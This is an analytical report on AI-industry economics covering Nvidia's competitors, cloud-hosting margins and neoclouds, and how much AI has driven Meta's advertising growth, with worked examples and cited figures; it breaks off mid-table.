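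Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in its fiscal year to November 2025. In March 2026 Tan told investors he expected more than $100 billion from AI chips in 2027. Nvidia's forecast for roughly the same period is more than seven times as large, but the comparison understates the threat to Nvidia because custom chips are cheaper, so a dollar spent at Broadcom can replace more than a dollar of Nvidia's sales.

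Anthropic is also the largest outside user of Amazon's Trainium. Amazon says Trainium offers 30 to 40% better value than comparable GPUs. In February 2026 it said that Trainium and Graviton, its ordinary server processor, had combined annual revenue of more than $10 billion. That is far less than Nvidia's revenue, but it excludes much of the benefit to Amazon, which also uses the chips for its own services and can cite them when it negotiates with Nvidia.

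Large buyers are adding other chips without giving up Nvidia's. Nvidia said in its results announcement that Meta plans to expand its use of Vera Rubin, and that Anthropic is getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers and helping to adapt Nvidia's future designs to its own models. While every kind of AI chip is scarce, such customers buy whatever they can get, and they could choose freely among chips only if there were enough of each kind.

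### AMD

AMD is Nvidia's closest direct competitor and, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to anyone. Its data center revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, was $16.6 billion in 2025. It has signed much larger contracts with OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and with Meta, which agreed to the same amount in February 2026.

AMD gave Meta, as it had given OpenAI, the right to buy about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing. This works like a large discount, though AMD's shareholders bear the cost and the list price of its chips stays the same. The contracts show that the biggest buyers will accept a supplier other than Nvidia if the terms are good enough. They also suggest that AMD could not win such orders on the quality of its chips alone, or was unwilling to wait until it could.

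Nvidia reported that it won every test in the latest training round of MLPerf, an industry comparison of AI hardware. Chip makers choose which tests to enter, and the results don't include prices, so a slower chip can still be the better purchase. AMD may be most useful to customers as an alternative they can mention when negotiating with Nvidia.

### China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, Nvidia said that China and other affected markets had recently accounted for 20 to 25% of its data center revenue. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, but the government then restricted several of those.

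After the American government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese customers bought very few. Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). In May to July 2026, sales to China of Hopper chips, an older generation, made up less than 1% of data center revenue. In its latest forecast, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center processors in China.

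Losing sales in China has cost Nvidia little so far. Morningstar reports that supply was limiting Nvidia's forecast growth for fiscal 2028, so most chips it might have sent to China can go to other buyers. The loss will matter more when supply catches up with demand. If Nvidia still had its old share of the Chinese market, China would be worth more than $25 billion a quarter to it today. Export controls have also given Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a large home market with little American competition. They give programmers there a reason to write software that doesn't need CUDA, too. If Chinese chips become good enough to sell abroad, Nvidia could face new competitors in countries where it now has few.

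### The DeepSeek share fall

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best on many tests. DeepSeek had reported a cost of only $5.6 million for the main training run of R1's base model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

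Nvidia's data center revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. It has risen every quarter since and has now tripled. Gross margin has stayed above 70%, except in the quarter when Nvidia took a charge on its H20 chips. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and models like R1 use a lot of computing to answer because they first write out long chains of reasoning.

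The episode is good evidence that a cheaper way to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce spending on chips quickly. It doesn't prove that greater efficiency always increases chip sales, because demand also grew for other reasons in those two years.

### What would settle the question

Nvidia has earned its recent margins during a shortage, when suppliers can sell almost any good AI chip. This makes it hard to tell how much of the margin comes from CUDA and networking, which could last, and how much from scarcity, which should not. The best test would be a few quarters in which customers could get Nvidia's chips, TPUs and AMD's GPUs without waiting. If Nvidia's gross margin stayed above 70% throughout, the case for a lasting advantage would be strong. If it fell toward the 65% of fiscal 2022, scarcity would better explain why recent margins have been higher.

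Memory prices are an earlier test of why Nvidia's margin is falling. If they drop and the margin returns to about 75%, suppliers' prices caused the decline. If they drop and the margin keeps falling, Nvidia is probably cutting its own prices to keep customers.

Investors can also check whether custom chips are replacing Nvidia's by comparing Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies with what those companies spend. The five largest spenders planned to raise capital expenditure by about 80% in 2026, while Nvidia's sales to its largest customers rose 71% in the year to October. The groups and periods don't match exactly, and higher memory and construction costs could explain a gap of this size. A gap that widened for several quarters, while Broadcom's sales grew faster than Nvidia's, would be much better evidence of a shift to custom chips.

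## Whether cloud hosting stays profitable

Cloud providers pay Nvidia's high prices and still earn good profits. From July to September 2026, AWS and Google Cloud had a combined operating margin of about 38%. But customers were competing for scarce chips at the time, and rental prices could fall a long way once the shortage ends.

### How cloud providers charge for AI

The simplest way to sell AI computing is to rent out accelerators by the hour. The customer can stop at any time, so the provider charges a higher price to cover the risk that its chips will sit idle.

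Large customers usually reserve capacity for years at a lower price. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). That is about $6.8 billion a year, or 5% of Azure's current revenue.

Providers also sell access to other companies' models and keep part of the price. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and Amazon's cut is $20. Anthropic gets $80, but pays Amazon some of it for the chips that ran the model. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy predicts that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the service through which AWS rents out ordinary computers. The number of tokens Bedrock handles grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while the largest American companies'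 spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, Amazon's revenue per token fell by about 60%.

AI work also increases sales of older cloud services. An AI agent that handles refunds has to look up orders in a database, store a record of what it did and run software on ordinary processors. Providers probably earn higher margins on these services than on rented chips, because customers find it harder to move a database than to rent a chip somewhere else. If AI computing had a margin of 20% and the older services 50%, a customer who spent $100 on AI computing and $50 on the older services would bring in $45 of profit, a combined margin of 30%.

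European regulators may make it easier for customers to leave their cloud provider. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Azure should count as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant online platforms, according to *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026). The act bars gatekeepers from preventing customers from switching to a rival. The Commission expects to decide by the end of the year.

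### The profit on one rented accelerator

In a hypothetical example, a provider spends $40,000 on a chip and $20,000 on its share of the server, network and building, and expects all of it to last five years. The chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts all year, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers pay $3.50 an hour and rent the chip for 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours.

| One accelerator | Per year |
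|---|---:|
| Rent | $24,530 |
| Depreciation | −$12,000 |
| Electricity | −$1,050 |
| Upkeep | −$950 |
| Staff, software and sales | −$3,000 |
| **Operating profit** | **$7,530** |

The operating margin is 31%. The next table shows how profit changes when one input gets 10% worse and the others stay the same.

| Change | Profit | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hourly price falls 10% | $5,070 | −33% |
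| Hours rented fall 10% | $5,070 | −33% |
| Chip, server and building cost 10% more | $6,330 | −16% |
| Electricity costs 10% more | $7,420 | −1% |

The hourly price and the hours rented matter equally in the table, but the price can change much more. The provider breaks even if the price falls 31%, to $2.43 an hour, or if customers rent the chip only 55% of the time. Providers can often avoid such low use by cutting the price or signing a long contract. A customer who commits to paying $2.80 for every hour of the year brings in the same revenue as customers who pay $3.50 for 80% of the hours.

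Chips also tend to rent for less as they age and better ones appear. If the price in the example fell by 15% each year, the provider would lose money in the fourth and fifth years, and its total profit over five years would drop from about $37,600 to $6,000. The rental price late in a chip's life is therefore the most important number in the calculation and the hardest to predict.

In a glut, the price could go well below $2.43. The provider has already paid for the chip and can't recover that money by switching it off. It is better off renting out the chip at any price that covers electricity, upkeep and staff, which together cost about 71 cents an hour in the example.

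Actual prices have moved in both directions. In June 2025 AWS cut the hourly list price of servers with Nvidia's H100 chips by 44%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving some AI chips for short periods by about 15%. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so AWS's revenue changes by less than these figures suggest. But in the example, a 44% cut would turn the profit into a loss, and a 15% increase would raise the profit by almost half.

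### When AI began to matter

Cloud growth was slowing when ChatGPT appeared, partly because customers were trying to cut their bills after the pandemic. The table compares the third quarter of each year since.

| July to September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud infrastructure market ($ billion) | 68 | 84 | 107 | 168 |
| Market growth | 18% | 23% | 28% | 55% |
| AWS growth | 12% | 19% | 20% | 39% |
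| Azure growth | 29% | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| Google Cloud growth | 22% | 35% | 34% | 103% |
| AWS operating margin | 30% | 38% | 35% | 39% |
| Google Cloud operating margin | 3% | 17% | 24% | 36% |

The market figures come from Synergy Research Group. Its *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that the market's growth rate had risen for 11 quarters in a row, so the increases began at the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Synergy attributes most of the acceleration to generative AI.

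Microsoft told investors that AI services contributed about 3 percentage points of Azure's 29% growth in the third quarter of 2023, and about 12 points of its 33% growth a year later. Without AI, Azure's growth would have slowed from about 26% to 21%. In October 2024, Microsoft expected its AI revenue to pass an annual rate of $10 billion in the next quarter, still only about 6% of its cloud revenue at the time.

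The largest increases are much more recent. Quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure rose by more than $7.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025, which *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025) called a record by far. It rose by about $25 billion between the same quarters of 2026.

The three providers' revenues aren't fully comparable. Microsoft used to report only a growth rate for Azure in its quarterly results. In September 2026 it published a dollar figure for the first time, $29.4 billion for April to June, Constantin reports. It also narrowed its definition of Azure, removing a security assistant, some healthcare products and cloud services from GitHub, its site for programmers. In October it reported Azure revenue of $33.2 billion for July to September, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop,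 2026).

Google Cloud's $30.7 billion in revenue includes sales of office software and complete TPU systems. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called those systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). The hosting business itself has therefore probably grown by less than 103%. Customers who buy a system pay once, while those who rent keep paying, so some of Google Cloud's revenue could now fall as suddenly as a chip maker's.

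### Scarcity and margins

AWS's latest operating margin of 38.7% and Google Cloud's 36.2% were higher than a year earlier, even though both companies were spending heavily on new data centers. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $13.0 billion over the year and its profit by $6.4 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $15.5 billion and its profit by $7.5 billion. Each kept about 49 cents of every additional dollar of revenue as profit.

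This is partly because providers start deducting a data center's cost from profit only when it opens, so most of this year's capital expenditure has not yet reduced profits. Sales and research costs have also grown more slowly than revenue. Google Cloud made its first quarterly profit only in early 2023, and a business with high fixed costs usually becomes more profitable as it grows.

AWS's margin gains have mostly made up for an earlier decline. The margin was 38% in the third quarter of 2024 and 39.5% at the start of 2025, then fell to about 35% later that year, when Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance across the company.

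Scarcity raises margins mainly by keeping chips rented more of the time. In the rental example, a provider's margin rises from 8% to 38% if it rents out its chip 90% of the time instead of 60%, at the same hourly price. Providers with waiting lists also have no reason to offer discounts.

But AWS's margin was about 30% in 2021, long before the shortage of AI chips, and about the same in the third quarter of 2023, when AI was a small part of its business. In both periods, customers paid mostly for ordinary computing, storage and databases. Scarcity is therefore unlikely to explain more than about a quarter of AWS's current margin, unless AI has made the older services less profitable. It could explain much more of Google Cloud's margin, which has never been this high in a market with spare capacity.

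Microsoft's accounts suggest that AI earns less than older cloud services. *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* says the gross margin of the company's cloud products fell to 68% in late 2025 because it was expanding its AI infrastructure. A year later, operating profit in the segment that contains Azure and Office grew slightly more slowly than revenue.

None of the three companies publishes a margin for AI alone. Millward reports that Jassy told investors Amazon's AI margins were "rapidly improving" and well ahead of where AWS's original business had been at a similar stage. AI was probably still less profitable than the rest of AWS, since he did not claim otherwise.

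### The shortage of finished data centers

In October 2026 all three companies said they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers wanted it:

- **Amazon:** Customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026).
- **Microsoft:** Some of the companies that provide it with additional capacity delivered late. Azure still beat analysts' forecast of $32.3 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*.
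- **Alphabet:** Supply limited its sales, and it began adding capacity from outside companies at the end of the quarter, Sean reports.

Executives have a reason to stress demand when investors worry about spending. But they have also been too optimistic about how soon the capacity shortage would end. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected supply to roughly match demand by the middle of that year. By October she expected the shortage to last at least until June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure sees 40% revenue growth in Q1*. The company was still struggling to bring capacity online four months after that date.

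The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, also expects physical limits to hold back construction. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. It lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as the main obstacles. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the agency expects some will never open.

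In the rental example, electricity costs only $1,050 a year per chip, but the chip earns nothing without it. The provider could pay about eight times the normal price for electricity and still break even. Companies therefore install their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection, even though that power costs more.

Chip makers can expand faster than most electricity grids. If chips become plentiful while grid connections remain scarce, owners of working data centers can still charge high rents and will pay less for new chips. AWS, Microsoft and Google would benefit most, because they already own or lease more data centers with power than anyone else.

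### Neoclouds

The three largest providers' combined market share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has since returned to 61%. Because the market grew 55% in the latest year, the other providers' combined revenue must have grown by roughly 60%. Rounding makes that estimate imprecise, but smaller providers are no longer losing market share.

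Many of the fastest-growing cloud providers are neoclouds, which specialize in renting out GPUs. By late 2025, GPU rental revenue was growing more than 200% a year, and CoreWeave was close to becoming one of the ten largest cloud providers, according to Lightwave's *Cloud infrastructure services spending rose over $7.5B in Q3* (2025).

Neoclouds also rent capacity to the companies they compete with. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the neocloud Nebius at least $17.4 billion for capacity. Jassy told investors that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower on capacity rented from neoclouds than on data centers it holds on long-term leases. By his estimate, a provider with a usual margin of 39% would earn about 4% on the rented capacity. If a fifth of its sales came from that capacity, its overall margin would be about 32%.

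Jassy was praising Amazon's own strategy, so his figure may be unfavorable to its rivals. Renting can still make sense for a company that would otherwise turn customers away. It also lets Microsoft return the capacity when the contract ends, whereas Amazon would still own its data centers in a downturn.

Neoclouds' main weakness is the cost of borrowing. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on nearly all of its existing debt, a low rate it got because most of its customers have excellent credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%. A neocloud that borrowed the full $60,000 for the chip in the rental example would pay $4,200 in interest in the first year at 7%, leaving $3,330 of its operating profit. At 15%, it would pay $9,000 and lose $1,470.

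CoreWeave's operating profit did not cover its interest payments even before its borrowing costs rose. In the third quarter of 2025, it made an operating profit of $52 million on revenue of $1.4 billion, but paid $311 million in interest.

While chips are scarce, neoclouds do little to lower prices, since they can rent out everything they have. In a glut they would be more dangerous to large providers, because a neocloud with debts to repay would accept almost any price above its running costs. If it went bankrupt, a new owner might buy its equipment, with four years of use left, for $20,000 per chip instead of $60,000. That owner could break even at about $1.43 an hour, compared with $2.43 for a provider that had paid full price. Buyers of bankrupt fiber networks had the same advantage after 2001.

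### Oracle and developers with their own data centers

Oracle's results suggest that hosting AI developers can be a poor business, even for a company that already had many large business customers. In October 2025 The Information reported from internal documents that Oracle had earned a gross margin of only about 14% on renting out Nvidia chips in a recent quarter, and was losing money on some of the newest ones. Oracle then told investors that it expected its AI contracts to earn gross margins of 30 to 40% over their full term. Both figures could be accurate, because new data centers cost more than they earn at first.

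Even a 40% margin would be low by AWS's standards, because AWS earns about that much after paying for research, sales and administration, which Oracle would still have to pay for out of its 40%. Oracle would earn less, probably because developers such as OpenAI buy enough to demand low prices and need few of the databases and other services that make ordinary business customers profitable.

Large developers may also stop needing some of the capacity they rent. OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning their own data centers, although so far their needs have grown much faster than anyone could build. If that growth slowed, they would probably use their own data centers first and rent less.

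Developers can also compete with cloud providers. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, among other companies, according to Herrera. A developer with more computing capacity than it needs can rent out the surplus, as rivals once feared Amazon would do with its spare servers. But large companies with their own data centers still buy from the established providers. Amazon's latest results announcement lists Meta and Oracle among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS.

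### Which providers are most exposed

In November 2026 Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, puts them at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Most last five to eight years. Moerdler estimates that OpenAI will have spent $614 billion under its contracts by 2030, less than the $750 billion The Wall Street Journal had reported. He expects its annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

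These estimates assume that every project goes ahead as planned. OpenAI generally starts paying only when a provider delivers the capacity, so delays or cancellations would reduce the total. CoreWeave's contract is worth up to $22.4 billion, but that amount is not guaranteed.

Moerdler sees little near-term risk to the large cloud providers. He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing would be at greater risk if the shortage eased, because they depend on expensive loans and continued demand for leased capacity (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026).

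His reasoning holds as long as providers have waiting lists. If OpenAI gave up some capacity today, Amazon could quickly rent it to someone else. But if OpenAI could no longer pay its bills, it would give up capacity at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave at about the same time, which could end the shortage. Large providers would survive this far more easily than neoclouds, but they would also have to accept lower prices.

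In September Bernstein named CoreWeave as the company most exposed to a slowdown in training, according to Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown*. Shares in neoclouds had just fallen sharply, partly because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a more measured pace of development. AWS has some protection against such a slowdown because, Jassy says, well over half of its AI revenue comes from running models rather than training them. Companies that have built AI into their products would still pay to run the models.

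Investors seem to agree with Bernstein about who is at risk. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating among investors. The difference came from how OpenAI counts sales through cloud partners, so its business had not changed. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day, and Oracle's fell 6%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

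### When prices reset

If rental prices fall, the effect on cloud providers' profits will be delayed. Sean reports that AWS's contracts have an average of 6.1 years remaining, so many customers will keep paying today's prices long after new customers can get a better deal. Hourly prices for older chips should fall first, since anyone renting by the hour can leave at once. A drop of about a third that lasted for several quarters would be a serious warning, because it would be enough to eliminate the profit in the rental example.

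The next evidence will come when customers renew contracts that end in 2027 and 2028. If they can choose among several providers and still pay AWS or Microsoft more than a neocloud charges, they are paying for databases, security and convenience as well as chips. If they demand the neocloud's price, AI hosting is becoming a commodity.

AWS's margin before the boom, about 30%, is a useful benchmark for its margin once customers can get chips without waiting. If the margin is still well over 30% then, AI will have made cloud hosting a better business than it was. If it settles near 30%, AWS will have become much larger without earning more per dollar of sales. If it falls well below 30%, AI will have made cloud hosting less profitable than it was before the boom.

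## How much advertising growth AI has caused

Meta buys AI chips mostly for its own use, so it has to earn most of the money back from advertisers. Its advertising revenue from July to September 2026 was $63.06 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but its operating profit fell and its free cash flow turned negative. Meta said that AI had contributed to the increase but did not say how much, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

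### How an ad auction works

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software runs an auction for each advertising space in a fraction of a second:

1. *Retrieval* narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand that might suit the person.
2. *Prediction* estimates how likely the person is to click on each of those ads or buy something.
3. *Ranking* multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance. A shop that bids $20 per sale and has a 0.2% chance of making one gets a score of 4 cents. Meta also makes an adjustment for the quality of the ad.
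4. *Pricing* sets what the winner pays. In the simplest design, this is just enough to beat the runner-up.

Suppose two running shops and two bookshops compete for 10,000 ad showings. One shop of each kind bids $20 per sale and the other bids $18. Half of the showings go to runners, who have a 0.3% chance of buying from a running shop and a 0.1% chance of buying from a bookshop. The other half go to readers, whose chances are the reverse. A platform that can't tell runners from readers predicts a 0.2% chance of a sale for every ad. The two $20 bidders therefore tie at 4 cents per showing, split the showings and pay 4 cents for each.

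A platform with a better model shows ads for running shoes to runners and ads for books to readers. The winning running shop now has a score of 6 cents and pays 5.4 cents, which is the other running shop's score. The winning bookshop also pays 5.4 cents.

| 10,000 showings | Rough prediction | Better prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales by the two winning shops | 20 | 30 |
| Price per showing | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ |
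| Platform's income | $400 | $540 |
| Advertising cost per sale | $20 | $18 |

The winning shops sell 50% more and pay less for each sale, while the platform earns 35% more. But the platform gains only because similar shops bid against each other. Without the two $18 bidders, the running shop would have to beat only the bookshop's score of 2 cents, and the platform's income would fall to $200. The economists Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom warned in 2010 that very precise targeting could lower prices in this way. Meta and Google have millions of advertisers, so they face less of this risk than small platforms do.

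### Apple's tracking limits

Meta's predictions used to depend heavily on data from other companies. If someone saw a shoe advertisement on Instagram and later bought the shoes in the shop's app, the app sent Meta a record of the purchase, and Meta's models learned what kind of person buys shoes. In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused.

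Meta could then connect far fewer purchases to the ads that came before them. Its predictions got worse, and advertisers found it harder to tell which ads worked. In February 2022 its chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, estimated that Apple's change would cost Meta about $10 billion that year, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's advertising revenue fell 1% in 2022. A weak economy, a strong dollar and competition from TikTok also contributed.

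Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman, Bradley Shapiro and Robert Moakler measured how much such data is worth in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, a 2022 working paper. Their experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. For a random share of users, Meta delivered the same campaigns without data from outside its apps, aiming them at people likely to click instead of people likely to buy. The researchers also compared people who could see the ads with people who couldn't, so that they counted only customers the ads had brought in. Without the data, the median cost of winning such a customer rose 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19.

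The experiment removed all the outside data, while Apple's rule applied only to iPhone users who refused tracking, so the rule probably did less damage than the experiment measured. Still, the result is strong evidence that better predictions are worth a great deal to advertisers, and a rough indication of how much Meta could gain by making better predictions from the data it still had.

### How Meta responded

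Meta replaced many small models with larger ones that learn from activity inside its own apps. Three of them do most of the work:

- *Lattice*, introduced in 2023, shares what one model learns about one kind of ad with others. Meta has used it to eliminate about 100 separate models, according to the trade site PPC Land.
- *Andromeda*, which Meta described publicly in late 2024, handles retrieval. It can consider far more about each ad and person than the older software could.
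- *GEM* is a very large prediction model that Meta trains in much the same way as a language model. It is too slow to run in every auction, so engineers use it to train smaller models that are fast enough.

Meta's Advantage+ tools also automated the advertiser's work. A shop supplies a budget, a goal and some pictures, and the software chooses the audience, the placement and the mix of ads. By mid-2026 advertisers were spending more than $75 billion a year through these tools, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). That is almost a third of Meta's advertising revenue, but advertisers would have spent much of the money on Meta anyway, so the tools added less than the full amount.

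Meta's advertising revenue rose 16% in 2023 after falling in 2022. Better AI models helped, but so did Chinese retailers such as Temu and Shein, which advertised heavily to foreign shoppers. Meta said advertisers in China contributed 5 percentage points of its total revenue growth that year.

### Google and AppLovin

Google has automated its advertising in a similar way. Since 2021 its Performance Max campaigns have placed ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services without the advertiser having to choose among them. AI Max, introduced in 2025, shows ads on searches that the advertiser's keywords would miss and rewrites the ad text to fit each search. Google says that advertisers who turn it on typically get 14% more conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wants, at a similar cost.

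Even so, Google's main advertising business is growing much more slowly than Meta's. Revenue from Google Search and related services rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet’s Google Search & Other at 26%* (2026). It had risen 17% in the second quarter. Google's AI is at least as advanced as Meta's, so good AI alone can't explain Meta's growth. Meta can create more advertising space by keeping people in its apps longer, while Google can show search ads only when people search for something they might buy.

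AppLovin, which places ads in mobile games, is a clearer example of what better predictions can do. In 2023 it introduced a new version of AXON, the software that decides which ad each player sees. Its advertising revenue grew from $1.8 billion that year to $3.2 billion in 2024. Spending on game advertising was recovering too, but much more slowly. The improvement came from predicting what players would do, not from a chatbot or AI-written ads.

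### Splitting Meta's growth into volume and price

Advertising revenue equals the number of ads shown, called impressions, multiplied by the average price per ad. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's impressions rose 10% and its average price per ad rose 14%, which together give revenue growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). Meta reported 26%, and the difference is due to rounding.

| Quarter | Impressions | Price per ad | Combined | Reported ad revenue |
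|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | +14% | +10% | +25% | +26% |
| Q4 2025 | +18% | +6% | +25% | +24% |
| Q1 2026 | +19% | +12% | +33% | +33% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +28% | +27% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +25% | +26% |

Meta's quarterly advertising revenue rose by $13 billion over the latest year, with roughly $7.5 billion coming from higher prices and $5.5 billion from additional impressions.

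Meta's advertising revenue grew just as fast before the AI boom, so growth of this size doesn't require generative AI. In 2019, revenue rose 27% as impressions increased 33% and the price per ad fell 5%. Now Meta is growing from a base more than three times as large, and its prices are rising even as it shows more ads. A larger supply of ads usually lowers their price, so advertisers' demand must have risen considerably.

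#### What increased the number of ads

Meta attributed the second quarter's additional ad impressions to more users, more time spent in its apps and changes in how many ads it shows. About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, roughly 3% more than a year earlier. Meta had also finished introducing ads on its newer app Threads and was adding more kinds of ads to WhatsApp. Growth from this new advertising space depended little on AI.

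Time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10%, which Meta attributed largely to better recommendations. That is plausible, since AI chooses most of what people see there. But Meta's largest single improvement in ranking short videos increased the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%. Increasing use by 10% would take a long series of such gains, or help from popular videos and new features.

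#### What increased the price

Meta credited better-performing ads for the higher prices, but also mentioned a stronger economy. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* and Meta's own remarks indicate that a weaker dollar helped in the first two quarters of 2026. Currency was not a factor in the third quarter, when Meta's revenue also grew 26% at constant exchange rates, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*.

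Online shops were the largest source of growth in Meta's quarterly report, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). This is consistent with AI improving ads, because online shops can measure sales closely and respond when results improve, but a good year for online shopping could also explain it.

In the second quarter, Meta's ad prices rose 20% in the United States and Canada but only 1% in the Asia-Pacific region, while impressions rose 9% and 17% respectively, PPC Land reports. Meta uses largely the same prediction systems everywhere, so if they were the main cause of higher prices, prices should have risen noticeably in both regions.

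There are two ways to defend Meta's explanation. Advertisers may compete harder in the United States, which would let Meta keep more of the gain from a better prediction, as in the example of the shops. Asian growth may also have come mostly from cheap advertising space, which would lower the average price even if existing space became more expensive. Both are probably true to some extent, but a gap of 19 percentage points suggests that local economic conditions also had a large effect.

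### Ranking AI and generative AI

Advertising platforms were predicting clicks long before ChatGPT. Google's engineers published a paper on their prediction models in 2013, and Facebook's did so in 2014. These models are *ranking AI*, which chooses among existing ads. *Generative AI* creates text, pictures and video, and it became useful to most advertisers only after 2022.

Even a small improvement in the AI that ranks ads affects all of Meta's revenue because it applies to every auction, while generative AI affects only the ads made with it. More than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for creating ads by mid-2026, but many spend little on advertising, and some use the tools for only part of it.

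The distinction between language models and older advertising systems is becoming less clear. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta began using language models to choose promising ads for a person, instead of scoring each ad separately. An early trial of language models that study people's preferences led to 1% more conversions in apps advertised on Instagram. Meta also runs every public Instagram post through a language model to record its subject and tone, which helps the older systems decide whom to show it to. Both kinds of AI run on the chips that Meta has been buying, and the company attributes part of the improvement in its ad results to having more of them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*).

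### An experiment with AI-written ads

The best public experiment on generative AI in Meta's advertising comes from the company's own researchers. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

The first version of the tool imitated examples of good ads. To improve it, the researchers collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text and trained a scoring model to predict which ad in each pair had received more clicks. They then had a language model write ads, rewarding it for high scores and penalizing it for writing too much. They called the result AdLlama.

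For ten weeks in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. People clicked on about 3.3% of the ads from the AdLlama group and 3.1% of those from the other group. After adjusting for differences among advertisers, the researchers estimated that AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, a sign that they liked the model's suggestions.

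The random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of advertisers who chose to use AI with those who didn't. But the other group also had AI, so the result measures only the gain from a better model, not the gain from AI as a whole. The researchers measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear result. All of them work or used to work for Meta.

The experiment also doesn't measure Meta's income. The number of impressions stayed about the same, so Meta would have earned more only if advertisers had paid more for each one. The paper doesn't report whether they did. Some of the clicks might otherwise have gone to other advertisers, since people who click on one ad have less time for the next. That effect would grow if every advertiser had the same tool.

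The result can still give a rough upper limit. If a third of Meta's ads had improved by 6.7% within a year and advertisers had paid proportionally more for them, the average price would have risen by about 2%, a small part of the 14% increase.

### Meta's own tests

Meta regularly tells investors how much its latest ranking models have improved results:

| Quarter | What Meta changed | Gain it reported |
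|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Andromeda | 14% better "ads quality" on Facebook |
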